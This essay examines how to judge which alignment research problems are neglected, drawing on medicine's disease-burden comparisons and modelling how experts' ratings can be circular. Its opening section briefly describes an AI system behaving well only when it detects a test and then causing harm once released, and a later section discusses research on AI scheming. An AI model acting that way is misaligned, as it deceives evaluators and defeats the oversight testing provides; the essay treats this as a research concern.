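# Judging which alignment problems are neglected without an independent measure of importance

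## How medicine uses disease burden to judge neglect

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. People in the field often call particular problems neglected, meaning that they receive too little attention relative to their importance. Attention is the research effort a problem receives, measured in papers, money or working time. Importance is the expected harm the problem accounts for, regardless of how far research could reduce it. A problem with three hundred researchers can therefore be neglected even if a problem with three is not.

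Counting the attention each problem gets is tedious but possible. Importance is harder to measure because much of the harm that worries alignment researchers has not happened yet. Researchers argue that a problem is important by describing failure modes and threat models. A failure mode is a particular way an AI system can go wrong, such as behaving well only when it detects a test. A threat model is a stated chain of events by which an AI system could cause harm. For example, a system recognises that it is being tested and behaves well, the company releases it because it passed, and it then causes the harm the test was meant to prevent. Nobody can add up such chains the way a health ministry adds up deaths, so the field lacks an importance benchmark, a measure of importance to compare with the distribution of attention.

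Medicine has an independent measure of importance in disease burden. Researchers have used it since the 1990s to argue about which diseases science neglects, and their results show what a benchmark makes possible and how much disagreement remains even with one.

### Measuring health loss in one unit

The medical benchmark is disease burden, the total health loss a disease causes. Researchers usually measure it in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each equal to one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. For deaths, they multiply the number of people who died by the years each could still have expected to live. For illness, they multiply the number of people ill by the length of the illness and by a disability weight, which ranges from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. They then add the two results.

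Suppose a disease kills 1,000 people in a year, each of whom loses 30 years of life, and makes another 20,000 people ill for the whole year at a disability weight of 0.2. The deaths account for 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 DALYs and the illness for 20,000 × 1 × 0.2 = 4,000, so the total burden is 34,000 DALYs.

Chris Murray, Alan Lopez and Dean Jamison introduced the measure in work for the World Bank, which published the first estimates in 1993. One purpose was to draw attention to conditions such as low back pain and depression, which disable many people but seldom appear on death certificates (Tichenor and Sridhar, 2020, *Metric partnerships*). The project became the Global Burden of Disease study, now based at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle, which gets most of its money from the Gates Foundation. The study's 2017 edition covered 354 diseases and injuries using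 68,781 data sources. The World Health Organization (WHO) has published its own burden estimates, which do not always agree with IHME's.

### Comparing research with burden

Comparing research with disease burden requires sorting both into the same categories. Librarians index medical papers under one set of headings, hospitals bill under another, and the burden study sorts deaths and illnesses under a third. A table that matches research topics to the harms they are meant to reduce is called a crosswalk, and a bad one can make a disease look neglected by missing the papers on it. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, built their crosswalk by having the language model GPT-4o judge roughly a million pairings of 5,032 index headings with 180 causes of ill health. As a check, two cardiologists matched the heart-disease headings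 by hand. GPT-4o was right on 86.1% of those headings. The traditional method, which uses billing codes, was right on 50.5%, mostly because it missed relevant papers.

Once the categories are matched, one standard method is regression. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compares what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on each of 29 conditions in 2006 with the DALYs lost to each in North America in 2004. It fits a straight line to the logarithms of both, which gives the expected funding for each level of burden. The measure of neglect is the residual, actual funding minus expected funding. Depression received $335 million, which was $719 million less than expected and the largest shortfall of the 29 conditions. AIDS received $2,902 million, which was $2,474 million more than expected.

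The line describes how this funder spends on average, which may be quite different from how it should spend. In these data, each doubling of burden along the line went with only 37% more money. At that rate, a disease with ten times the burden of another has an expected budget less than three times as large, so it can sit exactly on the line while receiving less than a third as much money per DALY as the other.

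The other standard method divides a disease's share of research by its share of the disease burden. A ratio below 1 means the disease gets less than its proportional share of attention. For example, if three diseases receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the research and cause 20%, 30% and 50% of the burden, their ratios are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. In *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020) used this method on 134 diseases, grouped by where in the world they do the most harm. Diseases that mainly affect rich countries had 34% of publications and 13% of the burden, a ratio of 2.6. Those found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, had 4% of publications and 14% of the burden, a ratio of about 0.3.

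These two methods can disagree about the same disease in the same data. Multiple sclerosis received 0.9% of the NIH money in the table Gillum and colleagues published and caused about 0.4% of the DALYs. Its share of the money was a little over twice its share of the burden, so it looks well funded by that method, but by regression it is $95 million short because the flat slope gives diseases with a small burden a generous expected budget. Gillum and colleagues also tried a model that adjusted for hospital use and in which a disease with no burden would get no money. Under that model, dementia went from $18 million above expectation to $524 million below it, and conditions around birth went from $297 million above to $194 million below.

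Ratios and residuals describe one disease at a time. Schmallenbach and colleagues summarize the whole distribution in a single number using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of shares differs from another. If p is a disease's share of burden and q is its share of research, the divergence is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all diseases, where ln is the natural logarithm. The calculation for the three diseases above is as follows.

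| Disease | Research share (q) | Burden share (p) | Ratio q/p | p × ln(p/q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | −0.183 |
| B | 30% | 30% | 1 | 0 |
| C | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.458 |
| Sum | 100% | 100% | | 0.275 |

A perfect match would give zero. For scale, Schmallenbach and colleagues put the real figure for the world at 0.18 in 2021.

The divergence can change depending on which distribution is the reference. The 2025 paper uses burden, so p is burden. In the example the choice makes no difference, because the two sets of shares mirror each other and swapping them gives 0.275 again. If the research shares were 60%, 30% and 10%, the divergence would be 0.585 with burden as the reference and 0.498 with research as the reference. With burden as the reference, a high-burden disease with little research dominates the sum, and one with no research makes it infinite. That suits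 a study of neglect, but it makes the result sensitive to very small shares. Schmallenbach and colleagues repeated the analysis with the near-zero shares left out or smoothed, and with other measures of distance, and got consistent results.

### What the comparisons have found

The largest of these studies covers 1999 to 2021 and uses 8.6 million links between 6.7 million papers and the diseases they address, sorted into 16 broad disease groups. Over the whole period, cancers received more research than their burden would suggest, while cardiovascular disease, respiratory infections, and maternal and newborn disorders received less. The divergence between research and disease burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019.

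The gap between research and disease burden narrowed because infectious and childhood diseases, which had always received little research for their size, were doing less harm, not because research had shifted toward them. Schmallenbach and colleagues tested this by recalculating the divergence over the two decades with either research or burden held at its 1999 values. When only burden changed, the curve almost matched the real one. The divergence did not fall at all when only research changed, and allowing research ten years to respond made no difference. Noncommunicable diseases widened the gap. The one clear case of research following burden was COVID-19. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis went from 3% of disease research in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years, as their share of burden doubled from 8% to 16%.

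The frozen-share exercise shows that a shrinking gap is poor evidence that anyone responded to it. It cannot show that research did nothing for health, because earlier research may have caused some of the fall in infectious disease, as the authors acknowledge.

The NIH studies point to the same inertia. In 1996, DALYs accounted for 39% of the variation in funding between diseases. In 1998, at the request of Congress, the Institute of Medicine advised the agency to give burden more weight. Gillum and colleagues found that in 2006 DALYs accounted for 33% of the variation. *Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) found that DALYs accounted for 29% of the variation across 46 diseases in 2019. A disease's funding in 2008 predicted its 2019 funding much better, with a correlation of 0.88.

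Once the model included past funding, burden was no longer statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of inertia than it seems, because the model included burden figures for both 2008 and 2019, and for most diseases these are so similar that 46 data points cannot separate their effects. Better evidence is the correlation of only 0.08 between changes in burden and changes in funding. The share of US burden due to drug use disorders rose by 58%, while funding for them rose by 25%. For Alzheimer's disease and other dementias, the burden share rose by 4% and funding by 352%.

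Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013), writing in the *Milbank Quarterly*, did find the NIH responsive to disease burden. They compared 2008 funding for 107 diseases with deaths and hospitalizations instead of DALYs, and the relationship was strong and statistically significant. They also found some evidence that money for clinical trials followed burden more closely than other grants did. They suggest that such grants act as a safety valve, letting Congress and patient groups press for particular diseases. The choice of measure is part of why studies disagree, but probably not all of it. Among the 29 conditions that Gillum and colleagues studied, deaths accounted for only 8% of the variation in funding and hospital discharges for 11%, so the list of diseases matters too.

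The arithmetic also affects the result. In *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, Carter and Gevorkian used plain percentages, where most others had taken logarithms. For 27 diseases, they found almost no relationship between funding and any of five measures of burden. Without logarithms, one extreme case can dominate the result, and here it was HIV/AIDS, which had very high funding and a very low burden. Leaving it out raised the share of variation in funding that DALYs explain from almost nothing to about 13% on average.

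Researchers have no agreed standard for how closely funding should match disease burden. *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding* reports that NIH funding and DALYs shared 31% of their variation across 38 disease categories in 2017, and calls this a sign of "proportionate allocation". Gillum and colleagues had called 33% a modest correlation. Even a high correlation would not show that funding is proportional to burden. If a funder spent in proportion to the square root of burden, funding and burden would correlate perfectly on logarithmic axes, but the diseases with the largest burden would receive the least money per DALY.

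A judgment of neglect also depends on whose disease burden is counted. Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014), in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, examined 111 conditions and found that worldwide DALYs explained none of the distribution of research. Within countries, however, burden did predict research. For every 10 million DALYs a disease caused in a country, that country's researchers published about 74% more papers on it. Researchers studied the illnesses around them, and most researchers work in rich countries, so the same body of work can respond to the needs of those countries while neglecting diseases that are common elsewhere.

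A US National Academies committee reviewed much of this literature and added its own comparison in *Aligning Investments in Therapeutic Development with Therapeutic Need* (2025). It observed that lists of underfunded diseases vary with the data, methods and values used to make them, but some results recur. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, is underfunded relative to its burden in many of the studies the committee reviewed and in all four models that Gillum and colleagues tabulate. AIDS is overfunded relative to its burden in all four. The results differ mostly for diseases between these extremes.

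Even an undisputed gap between a disease's share of research and its share of burden does not prove that money is in the wrong place. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues warn against expecting research to match burden one to one. They give the example of complications in childbirth, where good treatments exist but do not reach the women who need them, so more biomedical research is not the remedy. Research on one disease can also help treat another. Carter and Gevorkian note that HIV drugs led to treatments for hepatitis C. Burden also changes over time. Alzheimer's disease will probably cause the loss of more healthy years in the future than it does now, which is a reason to fund it beyond its present share of burden. A comparison with burden can therefore establish that a disease gets less attention than its importance would suggest, but not whether more research would help.

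### Four tests of a benchmark

Although these researchers disagree, they all judge neglect against disease burden, which does not come from the research literature. Disease burden has four properties that make this possible, and any substitute for it in another field should have them too.

The Global Burden of Disease study can include problems that nobody researches, because it starts with what kills and disables people. A list drawn up from papers and grants would leave out the most neglected problems, those with no papers, grants or specialists. *Global burden of 369 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories*, the main paper of the 2019 edition, describes its list of causes as mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. Each cause on the list also needs an estimate, because readers tend to take a blank for a zero. According to *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical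 Diseases*, the original study developed special methods for causes with little data so that they would not implicitly count as no burden.

Medicine also measures disease burden in a single unit, which lets researchers add up the burden of different diseases and calculate each one's share of the total. They could not add deaths from malaria to cases of migraine without first converting both to the same unit. If each problem had its own scale, they could say little more than that a problem is large for its kind.

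The third property is that the people who produce the measure have no stake in the research it will be used to judge. Before the burden study, according to Tichenor and Sridhar, separate WHO programmes estimated the toll of the diseases they worked on, and their estimates strongly tended to be too high. The first stated aim of the study's founders was to "decouple" the measurement of health problems from advocacy by interest groups. They were concerned about a form of circularity, in which a benchmark depends on the attention it is meant to judge. If a disease gets a high estimate because many specialists work on it, research and burden will appear to match.

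Finally, data on outcomes can correct estimates of disease burden. The tables assign each death only one underlying cause, so the deaths from each cause must add up to total deaths. *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* (Mathers, 2020) describes how the WHO kept its figures for each cause consistent with United Nations population and life-table estimates. Inflating the figure for one disease therefore means reducing the figure for another, and somebody will object. Surveys and death registers also provide checks case by case. A measure that starts out badly wrong can still be useful if evidence can show where it is wrong.

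### Where disease burden falls short

Disease burden passes none of these tests completely.

Many countries do not register most deaths, so their figures come from models. Modellers fill gaps with data from countries they judge comparable, usually neighbours with similar incomes. This is how IHME can publish malaria figures for the Central African Republic, where disease surveillance has been incomplete since civil war broke out in 2012. Tichenor and Sridhar point out that the estimates are weakest for countries with the weakest health systems, which are often the ones thought to need the estimates most. World Bank staff considered the IHME data for an index of countries' health and education but decided against using it because too much of it rested on scarce evidence.

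The size of the resulting error is hard to know, but the gaps between rival estimates give an idea. For 2010, IHME put malaria deaths at 1,238,000 and the WHO at 655,000. Most of the difference was among people aged five or over, where IHME counted 524,000 deaths and the WHO about 91,700. This was partly due to a judgement about how to classify the deaths of adults whose relatives described a fever of unknown cause. IHME's next edition gave 855,000, and *Why They Are Different* reports that the revision came without comment. With the original 2010 figures, the ratio of malaria research to deaths would have been nearly twice as high using the WHO's estimate as using IHME's.

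Outcomes also correct the estimates less consistently than the adding-up rule suggests, because in many places the total number of deaths is itself an estimate. *Reliable direct measurement of causes of death in low- and middle-income countries* reports that the burden study's and the United Nations' counts of deaths in those countries in 2010 differ by nearly 3 million. The paper also compares the models with a direct study of deaths in India, which found that cervical cancer killed 33,000 women aged 30 to 69 a year and breast cancer killed 20,000. The burden study estimated that breast cancer killed more Indian women than cervical cancer did. If the direct count is right, a funder who used the modelled figures to choose between the two would have chosen the wrong one.

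The measure also depends partly on attention. Health agencies and donors set up data collection where they already see a problem. Tichenor and Sridhar give the examples of cholera in Haiti after the earthquake and Zika in the Americas once the WHO had defined it as an epidemic. The burden of a disease is therefore more visible when donors already care about it. The Gates Foundation pays for nearly all of the burden study, is one of the WHO's largest funders, and has invested heavily in eradicating malaria. Tichenor and Sridhar suggest that the malaria investment may have influenced how IHME interpreted the malaria deaths. They offer no direct evidence of this, and the worry is more about the funding arrangement than about any particular number.

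Disability weights are a different kind of weakness, because no death register could correct them. They depend on a judgement of how bad a year of depression is compared with a year of blindness or with death. The burden study has changed whose judgement it uses, and since the 2010 edition it has relied on surveys of the general public. Doubling the weight doubles the burden of a disease that disables without killing, but the weight matters little for a lethal disease. In the example with 34,000 DALYs, doubling it from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the total only to 38,000.

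In the figures that Gillum and colleagues used, depression accounted for 4,564,000 DALYs in North America, of which only about 3,000 were years lost to early death. Its rank as the most underfunded of 29 conditions therefore depends almost entirely on the disability weight assigned to it. If its burden were halved, the ranking might change, but the regression line would still predict roughly $770 million of funding, more than twice what depression received. *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* argues that critics have spent too much effort on the weights, and that uncertainty about who has which disease, above all in Africa, matters far more for setting priorities.

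Some conditions are missing from the comparison. Ballreich and colleagues studied 46 diseases, which left out about a third of the US disease burden. The National Academies committee noticed that its own list omitted food allergies, which by one estimate affect more than 26 million Americans. Broad categories such as "cancer" can also hide differences in funding. Cancers of the brain and nervous system receive more NIH money than liver or oesophageal cancer, though their burden is similar.

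When a condition has no official burden estimate, the people most likely to produce one are those who think it neglected. Myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS) is a disabling long-term illness with no widely accepted laboratory marker and no approved treatment. In *Research update*, Mirin, Dimmock and Jason (2020), of whom Dimmock is a long-standing patient advocate, made their own estimate of its US burden by extrapolating from earlier data, and put it at double that of HIV/AIDS. Using the usual regression, the three concluded that ME/CFS received about 7% of the NIH funding its burden would warrant, which implies a roughly fourteenfold increase. A more recent analysis, summarised by the charity ME Research UK, counted only years lived with disability and put the figure below 1%, which implies an increase of more than a hundredfold. Both increases are very large, but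 they differ by a factor of seven or more because of the choice of measure.

An estimate made by people with an interest in the result can still be right, but an outside check is more valuable, and one exists for the number of people with ME/CFS. Mirin and colleagues used a range of 1 to 2.5 million Americans. Vahratian, Lin and colleagues (2023) reported in *Myalgic Encephalomyelitis/Chronic Fatigue Syndrome in Adults* that 1.3% of adults had the illness in 2021–2022, based on a US government health survey. That is more than 3 million people, above the top of the advocates' range. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the pandemic came between them and may have added cases, but the survey does not support the suspicion that the advocates inflated the number of patients. The burden estimate also depends on the disability weight, which the survey does not check.

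## How circularity arises when a field rates its own problems

Alignment has no equivalent of disease burden, so the obvious way to find out which problems are important is to ask the people who study them, since they know the subject best. But their ratings would be used to judge their own choices of what to study, so the ratings may be circular and make the field's existing priorities look better than they are.

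### How attention gets into a rating

The attention a problem already gets can affect its importance rating through five channels: the list of problems, the choice of raters, the available evidence, what raters stand to gain, and the funding that follows earlier ratings.

Before a field can rate its problems, someone has to list them. The easy way is to use the headings under which researchers already publish, but that leaves out any problem with no papers. Ideas about what belongs to the field can narrow the list further. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition of AI safety, the wider field that includes alignment research. Under this definition, a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They argue that this conflicts with how the field's researchers and organizations describe their work. If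 those descriptions are narrower than the definition, a list based on them will leave out some of the harms.

The choice of raters matters even if every rater is equally biased. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorts 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 34.9% of them. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 19.3%, and alignment training for 18.2%. Suppose a survey recruits 100 raters in the same proportions, and each rates their own topic one point higher than it deserves on a ten-point scale. The average for interpretability rises by about 0.35 points because about 35 of the raters work on it, while the average for a topic with one rater rises by 0.01.

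Research also produces the evidence that raters rely on. Of the same papers, 93.8% use automated metrics, about 1% study people, 0.8% draw on deployed systems and 0.4% audit a system. A rater looking for evidence of harm will therefore find more of it for a problem that shows up in an automated test than for one that shows up in a school or a welfare office. A careful rater would be less certain about an unstudied problem but would not rate it lower, because new research could show that it is either smaller or larger than people feared. Ratings become biased when raters treat missing evidence as reassurance. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose nine successful launches helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth.

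A large literature also doesn't guarantee sound evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot that coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Only one person coded the papers, and the confidence interval for the share of alignment papers that cite such a check runs up to 27.8%, but independent checking is evidently not the norm.

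Raters can gain from their own answers, since researchers whose problem rates highly should find it easier to attract money and students. They can also have an incentive to play a problem down. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes a former OpenAI researcher who said the bar there was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for talk of the downsides. A researcher who depends on donors worried about AI and one whose papers must get past a company's communications staff may skew the same rating in opposite directions.

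Finally, ratings influence funding, which pays for researchers who later become raters. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms inside neural networks, may be an example. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in it to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Transformer also quotes two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, on why their colleagues took it up: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." The people who joined for those reasons now count as experts on which problems matter. The topic may also have grown because the work looked promising. The loop can break, and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its interpretability work.

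### A simple model

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Put importance I and attention A on standardized scales, where 0 is the average problem and 1 is one standard deviation above it. True neglect is N = I − A. Suppose that each rating R picks up some of the attention a problem gets:

R = I + bA + error

The coefficient b is the strength of the circularity, and the error is random. Anyone who estimates neglect by subtracting attention from the rating gets

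R − A = N + bA + error

If b is positive, crowded problems look more neglected than they are, and problems with below-average attention look less neglected than they are.

Suppose problem X has average importance and gets a lot of attention (I = 0, A = 1), while problem Y is somewhat more important and gets little attention (I = 0.5, A = −1). True neglect is −1 for X and 1.5 for Y. If we ignore the error, measured neglect is −1 + b for X and 1.5 − b for Y, so X appears more neglected than Y once b exceeds 1.25.

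| b | Rating of X | Rating of Y | Measured neglect of X | Measured neglect of Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The importance ranking becomes wrong at a much smaller b than the neglect ranking does. X gets a higher rating than Y once b exceeds 0.25, although Y is more important. At b = 1, the bias exactly cancels the subtraction of attention, so the supposed measure of neglect is just importance. Asking more people does not help, because averaging reduces the random error but not the bias, bA.

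The threshold of 1.25 depends on keeping the ratings on the same scale as importance. An analyst could instead rescale them to have a standard deviation of 1. If importance and attention are uncorrelated, X and Y then stay in the right order however large b is, but some other pairs end up in the wrong order. With b = 1 and no error, the ratings have a standard deviation of about 1.41 before rescaling. A problem with I = 0.7 and A = 1 has a true neglect of −0.3 and a measured neglect of 1.7/1.41 − 1, or about 0.2. It therefore looks more neglected than a problem of average importance and attention, although it is less neglected.

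In the same model, suppose funders set next year's attention equal to this year's rating, and two problems are equally important but one starts one unit ahead in attention. Each round multiplies the gap by b. If b is 0.5, the gap shrinks to 0.5, then 0.25, and soon falls toward zero. If b is 1.2, the gap grows to 1.2 and then 1.44.

### Why ratings and attention cannot reveal b

In the model, the slope of ratings on attention is r + b, where r is the correlation between true importance and attention. A slope of 0.6 could mean that researchers choose important problems and rate them without bias (r = 0.6, b = 0), or that they choose problems without regard to importance and then overrate them (r = 0, b = 0.6). More data of the same kind cannot separate these cases, so the slope is not enough to estimate b. It does give an upper limit on b if ratings are on the same scale as importance and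 researchers do not, on the whole, avoid important problems. Then r is at least 0, so b is at most 0.6, which is too low to reverse the order of X and Y.

A second measure of importance could separate r from b if its errors did not depend on attention. Suppose its slope on attention is 0.2. That slope contains no b, so r is 0.2 and b is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The measure can be very noisy, since random noise makes the slope less precise without pushing it up or down. The government health survey that checked the number of Americans with ME/CFS comes close to this standard, because it asked the general public about the illness rather than relying on the people researching it.

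An event that shifted attention without changing importance could also be used to estimate b. If attention to a problem falls by 0.5 and its rating then falls by 0.2 compared with unaffected problems, b is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The closure of the FTX Future Fund is a possible example. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how the fund's grants expanded the communities concerned with existential risk from AI in 2022, before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. The bankruptcy did not make any alignment problem less important. To estimate b from the closure, someone would need ratings of the same problems from before and after, and a record of which problems lost funding. They would also have to account for any change the scandal caused in people's opinions of the whole community, and of some problems more than others.

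### Evidence from grant review

People who study grant review face the same difficulty. Reviewers may favour work close to their own because they are biased or because they can see that it is good. Two studies found ways to distinguish these explanations, and their results at first seem to conflict.

In *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Danielle Li (2013) analyzed records of 93,558 grant applications to the NIH. Li counted an applicant's work as close to a reviewer's if the reviewer had cited the applicant in the previous five years. Better scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants who had been cited by reviewers with those who hadn't would have confused closeness with quality. To separate the two, Li used the fact that NIH committees have permanent members, who do most of the initial assessments, and temporary members, who have less influence. The two groups have similar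 publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones. These applicants differ in how much influence the reviewers close to them have, but apparently not in the quality of their work.

Li also needed a measure of quality that covered rejected applications. Applicants often publish the proposed work anyway, so Li matched applications to papers that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them and counted those papers' citations.

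Each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, roughly what an applicant would gain from a quarter of a standard deviation more quality. These reviewers also judged quality better. An extra 100 future citations went with a 0.67-point higher chance of funding for applicants cited by one temporary member, and a 1.09-point higher chance for those cited by one permanent member.

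Li estimated that if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like any others, the research they funded would have produced 2% to 3% fewer citations and publications. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. But committees varied a great deal. In the 2013 draft, between a quarter and a third of them were less likely to fund applications that scored higher on Li's measure of quality.

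*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment at a US medical school in which each of 142 evaluators was randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease. Some evaluators had published on the disease, and others had no connection with it. They scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or what the other evaluators thought. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between the two groups' scores had to come from the evaluators, not the proposals.

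Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators gave the lowest scores to the proposals closest to their own expertise. Scores were about 0.9 points higher at the greatest distance from an evaluator's expertise than at the smallest, which is about half of the 1.7-point standard deviation that remained after the analysis removed average differences between proposals and between evaluators. Ranking the proposals by the scores of their closest experts would have moved them more than 30 places on average. The researchers think that experts notice more of a proposal's flaws, and they found no sign that evaluators were protecting their own interests.

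The two results are compatible. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were, argued their case in a committee and had a field to promote, while the evaluators in the experiment worked alone and blind. In the model, b could be positive for the NIH and negative for the experiment. With a negative b, experts would mark down the problems they know best, and crowded problems would look less neglected than they are. An anonymous survey of alignment researchers is more like the experiment, and a public list of priorities with grants attached is more like the NIH. The comparison is loose, because finding fault with a proposal is different from thinking its subject unimportant.

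In the same experiment, evaluators gave lower scores to the most novel fifth of the proposals, those with the most combinations of subject headings that had never appeared together in the medical literature. Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random, and they accept that highly novel proposals may have been worse on average. But if the effect is a bias, it could lower the ratings of problems with little literature even when the raters have nothing to gain.

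Neither study had an independent measure of importance. Li measured quality by citations, which are a kind of attention. A reviewer who could predict well what colleagues would cite would count as well informed even if those colleagues were all working on the wrong disease. The finding that expertise outweighs bias is therefore better evidence about choosing projects within an area than about choosing between areas, and calling a problem neglected requires comparing areas.

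### The shared outlook of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers may have more in common than the members of an NIH committee. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a single community with shared values and methods, held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Much of its money also comes from a few sources. Transformer, whose main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that the foundation has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. Donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, pay for many of the field's training programmes, including MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

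People who learned the subject from the same mentors and forums may also share its assumptions. Eric Drexler, who has long written about advanced technology, complains of an unexamined belief that any sufficiently capable AI system will resemble an animal, with a drive to survive. He says it "approaches dogma" and frames problems in a dangerously narrow way. If raters share this belief, they could agree that a problem is important because they all have the same kind of system in mind.

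*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) makes a more detailed case about research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, compares this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers were fond of their animals, had a great deal to gain from success and relied heavily on anecdotes. One of them, Herb Terrace, then recorded every session with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger of groupthink in scheming research, where a small, close-knit set of authors writes most of the papers. The analogy shows that such a group can be wrong together, but not that this one is. Summerfield and colleagues take the risk from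 scheming seriously, which is why they want better experiments.

Raters' shared background makes their agreement less informative, even when that background does not favour crowded problems. If any two raters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, then 100 raters carry about as much information as three independent ones (100/(1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3). Discussion can increase the correlation. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* reports experiments in which 369 evaluators scored research projects and then saw other people's scores. The evaluators were more likely to lower their scores after seeing lower ones than to raise them after seeing higher ones.

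Defenders of the field can reply that nobody can judge these problems well without getting involved. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain power and resources. Those who knew less about such concepts tended to be less worried, and the paper suggests that unfamiliarity explains much of the scepticism. That may be right, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject. The survey cannot separate the effect of learning about the subject from the views that led people to it, a weakness it shares with the slope of ratings on attention.

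The agreement may also reflect the truth. Researchers could have joined the field because they correctly judged its problems important, which corresponds to a high r in the model, not a high b. History gives this some support. Most academics regarded alignment as very fringe until recently, and the community worked on it almost alone for close to a decade. Money and prestige are therefore a poor explanation of why its first members thought it mattered, though they better explain how priorities within the field have changed since the money arrived.

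Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from different social groups. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of 25 interviews, found that researchers at frontier AI companies regularly discussed AI systems improving themselves, while academics were systematically sceptical. The participants still converged on the automation of AI research as a high-priority risk. The sample is small and MATS funded the study, but a shared employer or academic culture cannot explain the convergence.

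Much of the criticism is about whether the community overrates AI risk as a whole. This matters less when comparing alignment problems with each other, because a bias that adds the same amount to every rating leaves their order unchanged. Circularity arises only if the bias grows or shrinks with the attention a problem receives.

### Checks for circularity

A reader with the raw answers to a survey can recalculate each problem's average without the ratings from people who work on it. In the example with 100 raters, this removes all of interpretability's 0.35-point advantage. If the ranking barely changes, raters promoting their own topics did not produce it. Li's results are a reason to publish both versions, since the people left out may be the best informed. The check also doesn't detect favouritism toward neighbouring topics or assumptions that the whole field shares.

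Comparing insiders' ratings with outsiders' can reveal some of the remaining bias. Insiders may rate every problem higher, so the test is whether the gap between the two groups widens with attention. In the model, subtracting the outsiders' rating of a problem from the insiders' rating cancels its importance and leaves the difference between the two groups' values of b, multiplied by attention, plus error. A gap that grows with attention therefore suggests bias, though insiders may instead know something about the crowded problems that outsiders do not. Bias is still possible when the gap is flat, because outsiders who get their ideas from news coverage of popular research could share it.

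If raters skip problems they have never heard of, the problems that get the least attention will have the most blanks, and counting a blank as a low score will make obscure problems look unimportant. Leaving blanks out can cause the opposite error. If only 5 of 100 people rate an obscure problem and 4 of those 5 work on it, the average mostly reflects the opinion of its advocates. A survey should report how many people rated each problem and how many of those work on it.

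The list of problems should be fixed and published before anyone rates them, ideally starting from possible harms instead of existing research topics. Boudreau and colleagues did something similar when they defined their call for proposals by a disease and didn't mention the existing literature. Publishing the list early also prevents people from merging or splitting problems after they see the results. For example, the 761 interpretability papers in *Whose Safety?* could be one entry or five entries with about 152 papers each. If raters give each of the five the same score they would have given the whole, each will look more neglected than interpretability did as a single entry.

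## Using surveys of AI safety experts

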